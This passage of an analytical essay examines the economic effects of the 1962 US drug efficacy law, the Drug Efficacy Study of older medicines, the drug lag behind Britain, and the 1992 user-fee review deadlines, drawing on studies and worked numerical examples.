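The estimate may also be too high. The regulation variable starts in January 1962, so any decline that year counts as an effect of the law, although the year was mostly over when Congress passed it. Britain may also have been an imperfect guide to depletion. If American laboratories had specialised in antihistamines, corticosteroids and other fields where new discoveries became scarce in the early 1960s, American productivity would have fallen faster than Britain's under any rules. Grabowski and colleagues wanted to compare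 the two countries field by field, but companies did not publish their research spending in enough detail.

The counts are rough as well. Each drug counted toward the country of the laboratory that discovered it, whoever owned the laboratory, so a discovery at the American company Pfizer's British laboratory counted as British. A drug discovered in an American laboratory but launched only abroad did not count at all, even though patients there could take it. The baseline also covers only two years, because the British data began in 1960.

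After 1970 the difference between the countries almost disappeared. British productivity fell by more than half between 1966–70 and 1970–74, while American productivity fell by a quarter. Since 1960–61, productivity had fallen eightfold in America and nearly sevenfold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's 1971 efficacy requirement caused the later British decline, which would make Britain a second case of the same effect. But the figures would look much the same if research opportunities had run out later in Britain. American companies were also doing more of their research in Britain by the 1970s, which makes the two countries harder to compare.

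I would put more weight on the direction of the result than on the exact factor.

The extra American decline was large, its timing is consistent with the rules having caused it, and several of the known biases make it look smaller than it was. The factor could be 1.5 or 3, depending on details that can't be determined from the data.

### Differences between classes of drugs

Comparing classes of drugs within one country removes the need for a second country. Wiggins did this with American data from the 1970s in his doctoral thesis, *Product quality regulation and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (1979), which preceded his 1981 article. He estimated how regulation affected the number of drugs companies got from a given research budget, and then how it affected the size of the budget. Multiplying the two gives the total effect. For example, if regulation halved the number of drugs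 per dollar and led companies to cut research spending by a fifth, the number of new drugs would fall by 60%.

The British comparison measured only drugs per dollar of research, so it left out any effect on research budgets. That effect could matter a great deal, because research had become much less profitable. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced in 1966–72. They thought much of the resulting cut in research was still to come.

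Danzon and Keuffel report that Baily and Wiggins both found that the 1962 law greatly increased research costs per drug, though the effect varied significantly between drug classes. Yet when Wiggins broke down the original decline in new drugs by class in his thesis, he found strong support for the view that other factors had started it. These findings are compatible, because new drugs could have become rarer in some fields for scientific reasons before stricter rules kept the number low.

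The data by drug class are hard to interpret because depletion of research opportunities and regulation can produce the same pattern. Antibiotic innovation stayed fairly strong in the 1960s, perhaps because chemists still had good ideas. But proving that an antibiotic works is also easier than proving that a heart drug does, so the efficacy requirement would have been less of a burden for antibiotics.

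Economists have since used similar methods to study other rules. Chorniy and Bailey collected FDA review times for drugs approved between 1999 and 2005. In categories where reviews took three months longer, companies had on average one fewer drug in development. Slow reviews may discourage research, but difficult diseases could also cause both slow reviews and few projects. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* examines the 1984 law that made it easier to sell generics, and concludes that innovation is sensitive to policy. Danzon and Keuffel still relied on studies published between 1972 and 1981 for the effect of the 1962 law.

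### Small and large companies

A rule that reduces innovation overall can still benefit the largest companies. Suppose a small company and a large one are each developing a drug at a cost of $10 million. The small company expects to earn $15 million from its drug, and the large one, with its bigger sales force, expects $25 million. A new rule then adds $8 million to the cost of each project. The small company drops its drug because it would now lose $3 million. The large company continues and gains some customers who would have gone to the small company, which raises its revenue to $35 million. Patients get one new drug instead of two, while the large company's profit rises from $15 million to $17 million.

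*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) compared the effects of the FDA's rules on American drug companies of different sizes. Thomas measured size by research spending and used the British productivity trend to estimate what would have happened without the rules. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had only moderate declines, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost from lower productivity.

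Earlier figures from Grabowski and Vernon show how much innovation shifted toward large companies:

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with at least one NCE | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of sales of new drugs | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The four largest companies' share of sales of new drugs doubled, while their share of all drug sales barely changed, so the doubling was not simply a result of their overall growth. But the change came in 1967–71, several years after the law. This could be because drugs already in development took time to reach the market, or because research was becoming more expensive for other reasons and small companies could no longer afford it. These figures have no control group. Thomas's study has one, but it relies on the same assumption that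 Britain shows what would have happened in America without the law.

Large companies could also avoid some of the rules by testing drugs abroad. The FDA was generally unwilling to accept foreign trials as evidence, but because most drugs fail in trials, a multinational could test many drugs abroad and repeat the trials in America only for the few that worked. Grabowski and Vernon cite a survey of 15 large companies that did almost all their first human tests in the United States before 1966. By 1974 they were testing about half of their new drugs abroad first. A company with foreign factories and sales offices could also earn money from a drug abroad while it waited for the FDA. Smaller companies could license their drugs to foreign firms, but they had to find a partner and share the profits.

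### The long decline in research productivity

The number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling long after the 1960s. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that it fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 after adjusting for inflation, halving about every nine years. He and his colleagues named the pattern Eroom's Law in 2012, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's Law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. Over most of this period, approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year while research spending grew enormously.

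The 1962 law accounts for only a small part of the hundredfold decline in productivity. If it made each drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop, other causes must have multiplied the cost by about 45 to 55. The law's effect would equal roughly eight to eleven years of decline at the average rate. Grabowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in their shorter series. When they estimated the trend from the American data, productivity fell by about 10% a year before 1960 and 9% a year afterwards, with a separate drop in 1962.

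Scannell gives a more specific version of the depletion hypothesis. Chemists still have compounds to test and many untried ways for a drug to act on the body. But old drugs remain effective after their patents expire, so a new drug for the same disease has to be better than a generic that may sell for a tenth of the usual branded price. Companies therefore move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which animal and laboratory tests are bad at predicting what will help patients. This may explain much of the decline since the 1980s, when health systems began to favour generics, but it is a less convincing explanation for the early 1960s.

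Regulation may also have caused some of the gradual decline. Danzon and Keuffel note that the average number of patients in an application to the FDA rose from about 1,600 in 1977–80 to 5,300 in the late 1990s, though the law did not change as much as it had in 1962. In the 1990s the cost of human trials grew by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.3% for the earlier stages of research. The FDA's demands may have grown, but companies were also studying more chronic diseases, which need longer trials, and insurers wanted more evidence.

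Some of the lost productivity came from research methods that nobody should want back. Scannell points out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s used many patients as "experimental material", which may have been a very productive way to find drugs. The 1962 rules on supervised trials and consent were meant to restrict this kind of research. In a study that counts only drugs per dollar, these restrictions appear purely as a loss.

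Cost estimates also vary with what economists include. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average cost of a new drug in 2000–2018 at $173 million. Including failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and also including the cost of tying up capital for years raises it to $879 million. A rule that lengthens trials or makes more drugs fail can therefore cost much more than the extra tests themselves.

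The decline in productivity stopped around 2010, and annual approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell attributes this partly to genetics, which has made it easier to find drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. The average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so the number of approvals overstates the improvement.

The long decline also gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the 1962 law. Excluding a 2.3-fold drop attributed to the law, the number of drugs per dollar fell by an average of about 6% a year from 1950 to 2010. At that rate, it would have fallen by more than two-thirds between 1955 and 1975.

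## The review of older drugs and the value of proof that drugs work

Counts of new drugs per research dollar don't measure how patients benefited from the 1962 law. The most direct benefit should be that people stop taking medicines that don't work, so the size of that benefit depends on how many such medicines there were. The FDA had to find out, because the efficacy rule also covered drugs it had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone.

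### The Drug Efficacy Study

Congress delayed the rule for these older drugs by two years, until October 1964. The FDA then asked companies for data on their promotional claims, but they did not comply, according to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972). In 1966 a new commissioner, James Goddard, hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to judge the drugs.

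The project became known as the Drug Efficacy Study. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections*, 180 specialists sat on 30 panels, each covering a field such as allergy, psychiatry or surgery. Two panels reviewed about 300 heart and circulation products, according to the editorial *Cardiovascular Drugs*. Panel members read the manufacturer's case, asked for more evidence, searched the FDA's files and added what they knew from medical journals. They judged every claim separately, so a pill sold for anxiety, insomnia and high blood pressure would get three verdicts.

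The panels sent the FDA 2,824 reports between October 1967 and April 1969, covering about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies. The agency also applied the panels' verdicts to a larger number of similar products that companies had sold without approval, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*.

A panel could rate a claim effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. It could also choose "effective, but" if it had a reservation, or "ineffective as a fixed combination" if the product's ingredients should not be combined. The FDA reworded "ineffective" as "lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness". This was more accurate, because a panel without good trials to review could not know that a drug did not work.

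### What the panels found

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning, Incorporated* (1973), the panels judged about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs, about one in nine, were effective for every use their makers claimed. The final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), called the quality of the evidence poor. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, reported that the review covered 80% of the medicines Americans used.

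A drug that failed on some claims could stay on sale for the others, so fewer products failed than claims. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 (31%) not effective, with 167 still undecided. Medicines sold without a prescription did worse. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited a report from the same study that found only 25% of them effective.

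Medicines that paired an antibiotic with a second antibiotic or a sulfa drug were a particular problem. Five panels reviewed them and rejected about 40. The best known was Panalba, Upjohn's combination of tetracycline and novobiocin. A doctor who prescribes such a pill cannot adjust the two doses separately, and the patient risks the side effects of both drugs even if one would have been enough.

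### How long removal took

The panels finished in three years, but the FDA took decades to act on all their reports. It gave a company 12 months to find better evidence for a "probably effective" drug, six months for a "possibly effective" one and 30 days for one that lacked substantial evidence. These drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. Even when the deadline passed and the company had not asked for a hearing, the FDA often failed to withdraw the drug.

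The American Public Health Association sued the FDA. The commissioner had promised to publish every report by July 1971, but in February 1972 the agency still had 814 to evaluate, including 327 it had sent back to the Academy for a second look. In August 1972 the court ruled that the FDA could not keep extending the grace period that Congress had set, and that the agency needed a deadline.

Some cases lasted much longer. In 1971 the FDA rated Cyclospasmol, a drug for poor circulation, "possibly effective" for most of its uses, and it was still publishing notices about the drug 25 years later (Federal Register, 1996). In May 2026 the agency ruled that there was no substantial evidence that pills combining estrogen with a male hormone relieve menopausal hot flushes when estrogen alone has not. Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years, FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026) explains that one manufacturer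 had requested a hearing in 2003 and did not withdraw the request until August 2025. The FDA then postponed the ruling's effective date twice, the second time in August 2026, according to ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026). Five other proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines, and the products involved may stay on the market until those proceedings end.

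The delays support requiring proof before sale. A company waiting for approval wants a quick decision, whereas one whose drug is already on sale earns money for as long as the dispute continues. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise concludes that the FDA has the most power over companies before a product's release and much less afterwards.

### Why Peltzman found so few ineffective drugs

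The expert ratings that Peltzman used suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. This can be consistent with failure rates of 31% for products and 70% for claims, because the three figures count different things.

Suppose a company launches a new tranquilizer with four claims and can prove only one. It then sells three combinations of the tranquilizer with older ingredients, each with a single unproven claim. Six of the seven claims (86%) and three of the four products (75%) fail. But the company has introduced only one NCE, and it works, so the failure rate for NCEs is zero.

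The proportions make this explanation plausible. In Peltzman's data, NCEs made up only 42 of about 340 new products a year from 1951 to 1962. If 10% of the NCEs and 34% of the other products were ineffective, the overall rate would be 31%. Panalba would be one of the other products, since both of its ingredients were already on sale.

Peltzman's figure is more relevant for judging the drugs that never appeared. If about 25 NCEs a year were missing and they resembled the earlier ones, more than 22 of them would have worked. But the figure is little help in estimating how much patients spent on useless combinations, or on good drugs prescribed for the wrong purpose. He calculated waste from the demand for NCEs, so he left out most of what the panels rejected.

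The panels did not weight their verdicts by sales, so their findings do not measure the waste in dollars either. A rough calculation shows how large the savings had to be to change Peltzman's conclusion. His percentages imply that Americans spent about $5 billion a year on drugs. He put the savings on ineffective drugs at $100 million, or 2% of that, and the law's net cost at $250–350 million, or another 5–7%. The law would therefore have broken even if it had saved patients 7–9% of drug spending. The 31% of products that failed would have made up 31% of spending if they had average sales, and could have made up 7–9% with less than a third of average sales.

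This calculation probably overstates the savings. Some of the unproven drugs worked, and a patient who took Panalba still got tetracycline. Patients who gave up a useless pill often needed another drug, which might have cost as much. The drugs were also removed slowly, which delayed the benefit. But the calculation counts only spending, so it leaves out the side effects of useless drugs and the harm to patients who took them in place of something better. The panels' results suggest that Peltzman's $100 million was too low, but they don't show by how much.

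### Trials as a source of knowledge

Proof of efficacy may also help companies that make good drugs. Law draws on the economist George Akerlof's argument that when sellers know more than buyers about quality, bad products can drive out good ones. The legal scholar Ariel Katz applied this argument to medicines in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007). A "lemon" is American slang for a bad used car.

Suppose a course of a working drug is worth $100 to a patient and costs $60 to supply, including the research. A useless drug is worth nothing and costs $10 to supply. If half of all drugs work and nobody can tell which, a patient will pay at most $50. The maker of the working drug loses money and leaves the market, and only useless drugs remain. If a regulator keeps the useless drugs out, the patient can safely pay more than $60 for the working drug, and its maker can stay in the market. In this case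 an efficacy requirement increases the reward for developing drugs that work. A study that measures only the cost of each new drug can easily miss this effect.

Rebecca Eisenberg, another legal scholar, emphasized in *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007) that trial results are also useful to people who did not pay for them. A company that runs a trial voluntarily bears the whole cost and may learn something that ruins its product. Doctors, patients and rival companies benefit from the results either way, but the company profits only if they are favourable, so it has too little reason to run the trial. The AI Now Institute cites Amy Kapczynski's similar argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

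The Drug Efficacy Study supports this argument. The FDA invited every manufacturer to submit its best evidence, yet most of the claims lacked adequate support, even though some of the drugs had been on sale for more than 20 years. Amphetamines show why a single company might not produce the missing evidence. The FDA had approved nearly 30 applications for amphetamines and related drugs in the decade after the patent expired, so a company that paid for better evidence would have shared the benefit with many competitors. In the 1970s, FDA staff examined 200 trials with 10,000 patients and concluded that the drugs helped obese patients lose weight, but that the labels should recommend only short-term use.

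The law also determines whether other companies can use the results. After the panels found an older drug effective, it made little sense for every company copying it to repeat the trials, so in 1969 the FDA created a shorter application that didn't require them. Hemphill and Sampat trace the generic drug industry to that decision. Copies of drugs approved after 1962 had no such shortcut until 1984. More than 100 of those drugs reportedly had no generic competitor even after their patents expired, although companies had already proved that they worked.

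### Reputation, doctors and insurers

Critics of the FDA reply that the market has other ways to identify good drugs. Doctors may stop prescribing worthless drugs, and the companies that sell them may lose their reputations. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) cites off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. If patients do well on drugs prescribed this way, perhaps doctors can judge efficacy without the agency.

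But reputation is a weak check on many drugs because they are credence goods, meaning that buyers can't easily judge their quality even after using them. A patient who takes a drug to prevent a heart attack and does not have one learns almost nothing about whether the drug worked. Doctors see more patients, but they had prescribed the older drugs for years before the panels found most of the claims for them unproven. Off-label prescribing is also an imperfect comparison, because every drug involved has already passed the FDA's tests for at least one use.

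Insurers are a stronger check now than in the 1950s. They can refuse to pay for a drug, and the AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers an important second line of defence when the official review is not rigorous enough. But insurers mostly rely on trials that companies ran to satisfy regulators. An insurer that paid for its own trial would face the same problem as a drug company, since its competitors could use the results for free. Doctors and insurers can interpret much of the evidence, but they are less likely to produce it.

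### What late trials catch

The case for mandatory trials also depends on how often a drug that looks good in early trials does not work. In 2017 the FDA published *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results*, which covers drugs, vaccines and medical devices with promising phase 2 results. The larger phase 3 trials failed to confirm efficacy in 14 cases, safety in one and both in seven.

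One of the drugs was torcetrapib, which Pfizer developed to prevent heart disease. It raised "good" cholesterol by about 70% and lowered "bad" cholesterol, just as its designers intended. Pfizer then tested it on about 15,000 patients and stopped the trial in 2006, after 93 people had died in the group taking torcetrapib and 59 in the comparison group. Doctors would have had trouble noticing this in their own practices. Their patients' cholesterol would have improved, and deaths are common among people with heart disease. (The FDA does approve some drugs on surrogate endpoints like these, especially for cancer.)

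The FDA chose these cases because the results diverged, so they do not show how common such failures are. The agency says that typically only 25–30% of drugs move on from phase 3. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, and its partners found a higher rate in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), with 58% of phase 3 programmes leading to an application for approval.

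A drug that fails in development may still work, since companies also abandon products for commercial reasons. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development and Publication of Trial Results* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 new treatments that had reached late-stage trials. Of these, 344 failed, 57% of them for lack of efficacy, 22% for commercial reasons and 17% for safety. About 30% of all the treatments therefore failed because they did not work well enough.

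Trials also reject some good drugs. Suppose that 60 of 100 drugs entering phase 3 work, and that each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 2.5% of the time. The trials would pass 54 working drugs and one useless one, and stop 39 useless drugs and six that work. Without the trials, patients would have access to all 60 working drugs, mixed with 40 useless ones.

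These failure rates make it harder to believe that more than 90% of new drugs worked in the 1950s, when companies did not have to run such trials. But the comparison is inexact, because companies have since moved to harder diseases. Many drugs of the 1950s treated infections and other conditions where the benefit was easy to see.

Requiring a trial does not guarantee that others learn from it, either. Hwang and colleagues found published results for only 40% of the failed treatments. When results were not published, another company could spend years on a similar drug without knowing why the first had failed.

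## The drug lag and the review deadlines of 1992

Some of the drugs missing after 1962 were only late, and a delay harms only the patients who need the drug in the meantime. Researchers measured the delay by comparing when drugs went on sale in the United States and in Britain.

### Wardell's comparison with Britain

William Wardell, the pharmacologist whose work the FDA took more seriously than Peltzman's, listed the new drugs that companies introduced in either country from 1962 to 1971 in nine fields of medicine. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, give the results for 180 drugs:

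| On sale by the end of 1971 | Drugs | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| In both countries, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 years |
| In both countries, United States first | 25 | 2.4 years |
| In both countries, same year | 14 | None |
| In Britain only | 77 | 3.3 years so far |
| In the United States only | 21 | 3.2 years so far |

British doctors could prescribe 159 of the 180 drugs, and American doctors could prescribe 103. The 82 drugs available in both countries reached the United States an average of only about nine months later, after subtracting the American leads from the British ones. Most of the difference between the countries came from drugs on sale in only one of them.

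Some of those 77 British drugs reached the United States late and others never arrived, but a count that stops in 1971 can't show which were which. Cromolyn, which prevents asthma attacks, reached Britain in 1968 and the United States in 1973. Bethanidine, a drug for high blood pressure, was still missing from the United States when Wardell updated his study in 1974.

Wardell's figures also begin in 1962, so they don't show whether the United States already lagged before the law. Grabowski and Vernon's comparison starts in 1960 and covers drugs that American laboratories discovered and companies then sold in Britain. Two-thirds of the 57 that reached Britain in 1960–62 had gone on sale in the United States first, compared with only 29% of the 28 that reached it in 1972–74. American companies had begun to launch their own discoveries abroad before they could sell them at home, which is strong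 evidence that something had changed in the United States.

The lag continued through 1987. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977–87, found that 114 drugs had appeared first in Britain and 41 first in the United States. The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of that period. It was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and shortest for drugs against infections, at 0.8 years.

### Did the missing drugs matter?

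The FDA's position changed several times. In 1973 its officials told the Senate that Americans could get treatment as good as anyone's for every condition treatable with drugs. A year later the head of its Bureau of Drugs, Richard Crout, withdrew that statement. According to Seidman, Crout said that some of the drugs missing from the American market offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience, and called any lag in important drugs an "inevitable result" of the law's standards. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported that Commissioner Schmidt also conceded a lag but denied that Americans had gone without any important breakthrough. His successor, Donald Kennedy, argued in the 1978 article *A Calm Look at "Drug Lag"* that few of the missing drugs mattered.

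Wardell had tried to answer this objection by asking British specialists how they used the drugs. One was co-trimoxazole, a combination of two antibacterial drugs, which they rated their first choice for a severe flare-up of chronic kidney infection. They estimated that without it, more than half of these patients would be no worse off, but 11% would need to go into hospital and 7% would run a greater risk of further kidney damage.

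These answers help explain why the two sides disagreed. Kennedy could be right that the average patient had an adequate substitute, and a minority could still have suffered serious harm. Wardell pointed out in *Rx* (1979) that two drugs may look equally good in trials if each helps half of all patients, but together they could help everyone if they work in different halves. The same article reports that the United States was the 106th country to approve co-trimoxazole.

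One weakness of the survey is that the specialists were rating drugs they had already chosen to use. But American doctors were no better able to judge the drugs. When Wardell gave doctors in Rochester, New York, a list of 12 drugs, the average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them.

Britain had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill five years before the United States approved one. Benzodiazepines are much safer in overdose than barbiturates, the older kind of sleeping pill. Wardell also estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills in those five years, and that earlier introduction and official encouragement of a safer drug would have prevented a third of the deaths from sleeping pills. But American doctors could already have prescribed Valium or Librium for sleep, since both were benzodiazepines approved for other purposes. Much of the loss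 therefore came from the drugs' labeling, and perhaps from doctors' habits, rather than from the absence of a drug.

Wardell and Lasagna argued that earlier access to new drugs had done Britain little harm. They found that older, familiar drugs caused most of the serious reactions, and that British doctors used the riskiest new ones sparingly. Patients spent less than 0.25% as many days on guanoxan, which lowers blood pressure but can damage the liver, as on methyldopa, a common alternative.

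Practolol, one of the two heart drugs that Peltzman had named to the Senate, is a harder case. In 1979 Wardell estimated that it would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally after heart attacks. But *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) lists about 1,000 casualties from practolol in Britain between 1969 and 1975. The drug may still have been worth having for patients at high risk of dying, but its absence also spared some Americans serious injury.

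### Important drugs arrived sooner

The harm from delay also depends on which drugs are delayed most. Dranove and Meltzer (1994), in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, found that the average time from a drug's first patent application anywhere in the world to FDA approval had risen from 3.5 years to 13.5 years since the 1962 law. But they also found that companies developed the more important drugs faster and the FDA approved them faster, and concluded that earlier estimates had probably overstated the harm from the lag.

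Suppose one new drug saves 1,000 lives a year and arrives a year late, while nine others save ten lives a year each and arrive three years late. Multiplying the average delay of 2.8 years by the 1,090 lives that the ten drugs together save each year gives about 3,050 lives lost. The true figure is 1,270, because the drug that saves the most lives had the shortest delay.

This finding gives Kennedy's argument some support, but it doesn't mean the delays were harmless, because an important drug can arrive sooner than a trivial one and still be years late. Rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs, reached 50 other countries before the United States.

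### Testing and review

A drug can be late because the trials take years or because the FDA takes a long time to review the results. Testing takes longer than review. In the late 1970s, according to Wardell, trials in people took about six years and the review of the application about two and a half, so even an instant review would have shortened the process by less than a third.

Companies would do some of the testing even without the law, because they have to find a safe dose and learn which patients benefit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, which is highly critical of the FDA, accepts that much clinical testing would happen without regulation. The delay due to the law is therefore the time spent in review and on tests that companies would otherwise have skipped, and nobody can directly observe the time spent on those extra tests.

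An extra year of trials can reveal that a drug is useless or dangerous, whereas a year in a review queue adds no such evidence, except perhaps from patients taking the drug in other countries. The GAO, which investigates agencies for Congress, looked at 14 important applications from 1979 and 1980. It found that checking the companies' laboratory methods took an average of 182 days and was sometimes the only thing holding up approval.

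Individual reviewers could matter as much as the statute. FDA staff told Seidman about one official with power over heart drugs who distrusted what companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. It then changed management, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the lag had shrunk in most fields. Congress had not relaxed the efficacy requirement, so at least part of the earlier delay was avoidable under the existing law.

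### The arithmetic of a year's delay

Gieringer tried to estimate how many deaths a general delay in new drugs would cause. He judged that new drugs had lowered American death rates by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, mostly by preventing strokes and deaths from high blood pressure. He calculated that 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died per decade if every drug had come a year later. He compared this with the three worst drug disasters since 1950, each of which might have caused about 10,000 casualties in the United States.

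The calculation assumes that patients benefit as soon as the FDA approves a drug, but Gieringer himself gives a reason to doubt this. Drugs for high blood pressure appeared in the 1950s, but in 1960–62 only 12% of Americans with the condition had it under control. The figure reached 45% or more only after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. Most of the lives in his estimate also came from drugs approved before 1962, when reviews were short.

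His example of timolol is more specific. The FDA approved this heart drug for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after a published trial showed that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, roughly 4,000 to 6,000 people would have died because of the delay. Gieringer also counts the seven years since 1974, when earlier evidence for drugs of this type appeared, and estimates 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. The smaller estimate is more convincing because researchers spent most of those seven years still finding out whether the treatment worked. Even the smaller estimate may be too high, since doctors could have prescribed propranolol, a similar drug already on sale.

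A regulator can choose between releasing a drug and testing it for another year by comparing two expected losses. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden side effect that would instead make it cause 4,000 more deaths a year than it prevents. If the drug had this side effect and went on sale, doctors would take two years to discover the problem, and there would be 8,000 extra deaths by then. Another year of testing would have a 50% chance of revealing the side effect before the drug was released.

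Waiting costs 1,000 lives if the drug is safe, which is 95% likely, so the expected loss is 950 lives. It prevents 8,000 deaths if the drug is dangerous and the test reveals this, which is 2.5% likely, so the expected gain is 200 lives. On these numbers the drug should go on sale now. In general, waiting saves lives if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × L × T

where p is the chance of a hidden danger, d is the chance that more testing reveals it, H is the number of extra deaths before doctors would discover it on the market, L is the number of lives a safe drug saves each year, and T is the length of the delay in years. The next table changes one input at a time.

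| Case | Expected lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 | 200 | Release |
| A good substitute exists, so the drug saves only 100 lives a year | 95 | 200 | Wait |
| The chance of a hidden danger is 20% | 800 | 800 | Equal |
| Doctors need ten years to discover the danger | 950 | 1,000 | Wait, narrowly |
| The extra year is spent in a queue and reveals nothing | 950 | 0 | Release |

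The number of lives saved has to be measured against the best treatment already available, which is why Kennedy and Wardell argued so much about substitutes. Better post-market monitoring also makes early approval safer, because it helps detect harms sooner. Without monitoring, a rare side effect that looks like an ordinary illness could go unnoticed for years.

The example also assumes that the drug works. If there were a 40% chance that it did nothing, the expected loss from waiting would fall from 950 lives to 570. Another year would also bring more benefit, because a trial that showed the drug was useless would save money and lead patients to better treatments.

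### User fees and deadlines

By the late 1980s the FDA had been promising faster reviews for more than a decade. Econlib, an economics website, reports that 72% of the 46 drugs approved in 1985 and 1986 had already been available abroad, on average for five and a half years. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that gave the agency more money for reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to act on 90% of applications by set deadlines, which by 1997 were to be 12 months for ordinary drugs and six months for "priority" drugs, those expected to offer a major advance. It later cut the 12-month limit to ten.

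The deadline is a target for making a decision, which can be a refusal or a request for more evidence. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law forces the FDA to meet it. The evidence a company must provide stayed the same, so the act addressed the wait for review, not the length of trials.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. It stayed above the ten-month target partly because many drugs need more than one round of review. The 14 months saved were valuable to patients waiting for a good drug, but were only about 9% of the 13.5 years that Dranove and Meltzer found between patent application and approval.

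The fees probably don't explain all of the drop in approval times. In *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005), the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues found that approval times were already falling before the act, though more slowly. Gieringer reports that the FDA's earlier "fast-track" reforms had cut the average review for important drugs by as much as 40%, to 19 months, by the mid-1980s. Review times also still varied widely after the act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, found that reviews of drugs approved after 1999 took an average of 466 days and ranged from 46 to 1,827.

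The lag behind Britain disappeared in the same decade. The misleadingly titled *Drug approval faster in United Kingdom* (1997) reports an FDA analysis of 214 products that entered the world market from 1990 to 1994. The FDA concluded that it was ahead of the agencies in the other large markets it examined. Twenty-nine of the products had been approved in Britain but not in the United States, but the FDA did not consider them of major importance to American patients. Kennedy had made the same argument, and the FDA was judging its own record. Nearly three years of the period came before the user fees, so the fees can't explain the whole change.

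The United States now usually gets new drugs first. RAND's *Comparing New Prescription Drug Availability and Launch Timing in the United States* examined 287 drugs launched between 2018 and 2022 in the United States and 26 other countries. Among the other countries, Japan and Germany got drugs fastest, on average about nine months and a year after the United States, respectively, though some drugs launched there first. Slower regulators may be one reason, but companies also have a strong incentive to launch first in the United States because prices are higher there, and European health systems often negotiate a price before they pay for a drug.

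Some of the drugs missing from Europe may also matter little. Irene Papanicolas, who led a study described by the Brown University School of Public Health (2026), notes that new medicines are not all equally important. The study's most striking finding was about how companies handled drugs with little advantage over existing treatments. Americans made the same argument about the drugs they were waiting for in the 1970s.

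### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Berndt and colleagues compared the benefits and harms of the user fees. They estimated how much sooner the act had brought drugs to market, used sales data to calculate what the extra time was worth to buyers and sellers, and converted that value into a gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To put an upper limit on the harm, they attributed to faster review every death from drugs that companies had submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons. That limit was about 56,000 life-years lost.

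On these figures, the benefits were at least two and a half times the harm. The estimate of harm is too high in one respect, because it includes some dangerous drugs that would have passed a slower review too, but it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale. The estimate of benefits depends on what people paid for medicines rather than on how many patients lived longer, so it shares the main weakness of Peltzman's estimate.

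Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that the FDA had begun to make many of its approvals in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

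Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, the withdrawal rate for drugs approved just before a deadline could be from about 3% to 36%, with a best estimate of 10%.

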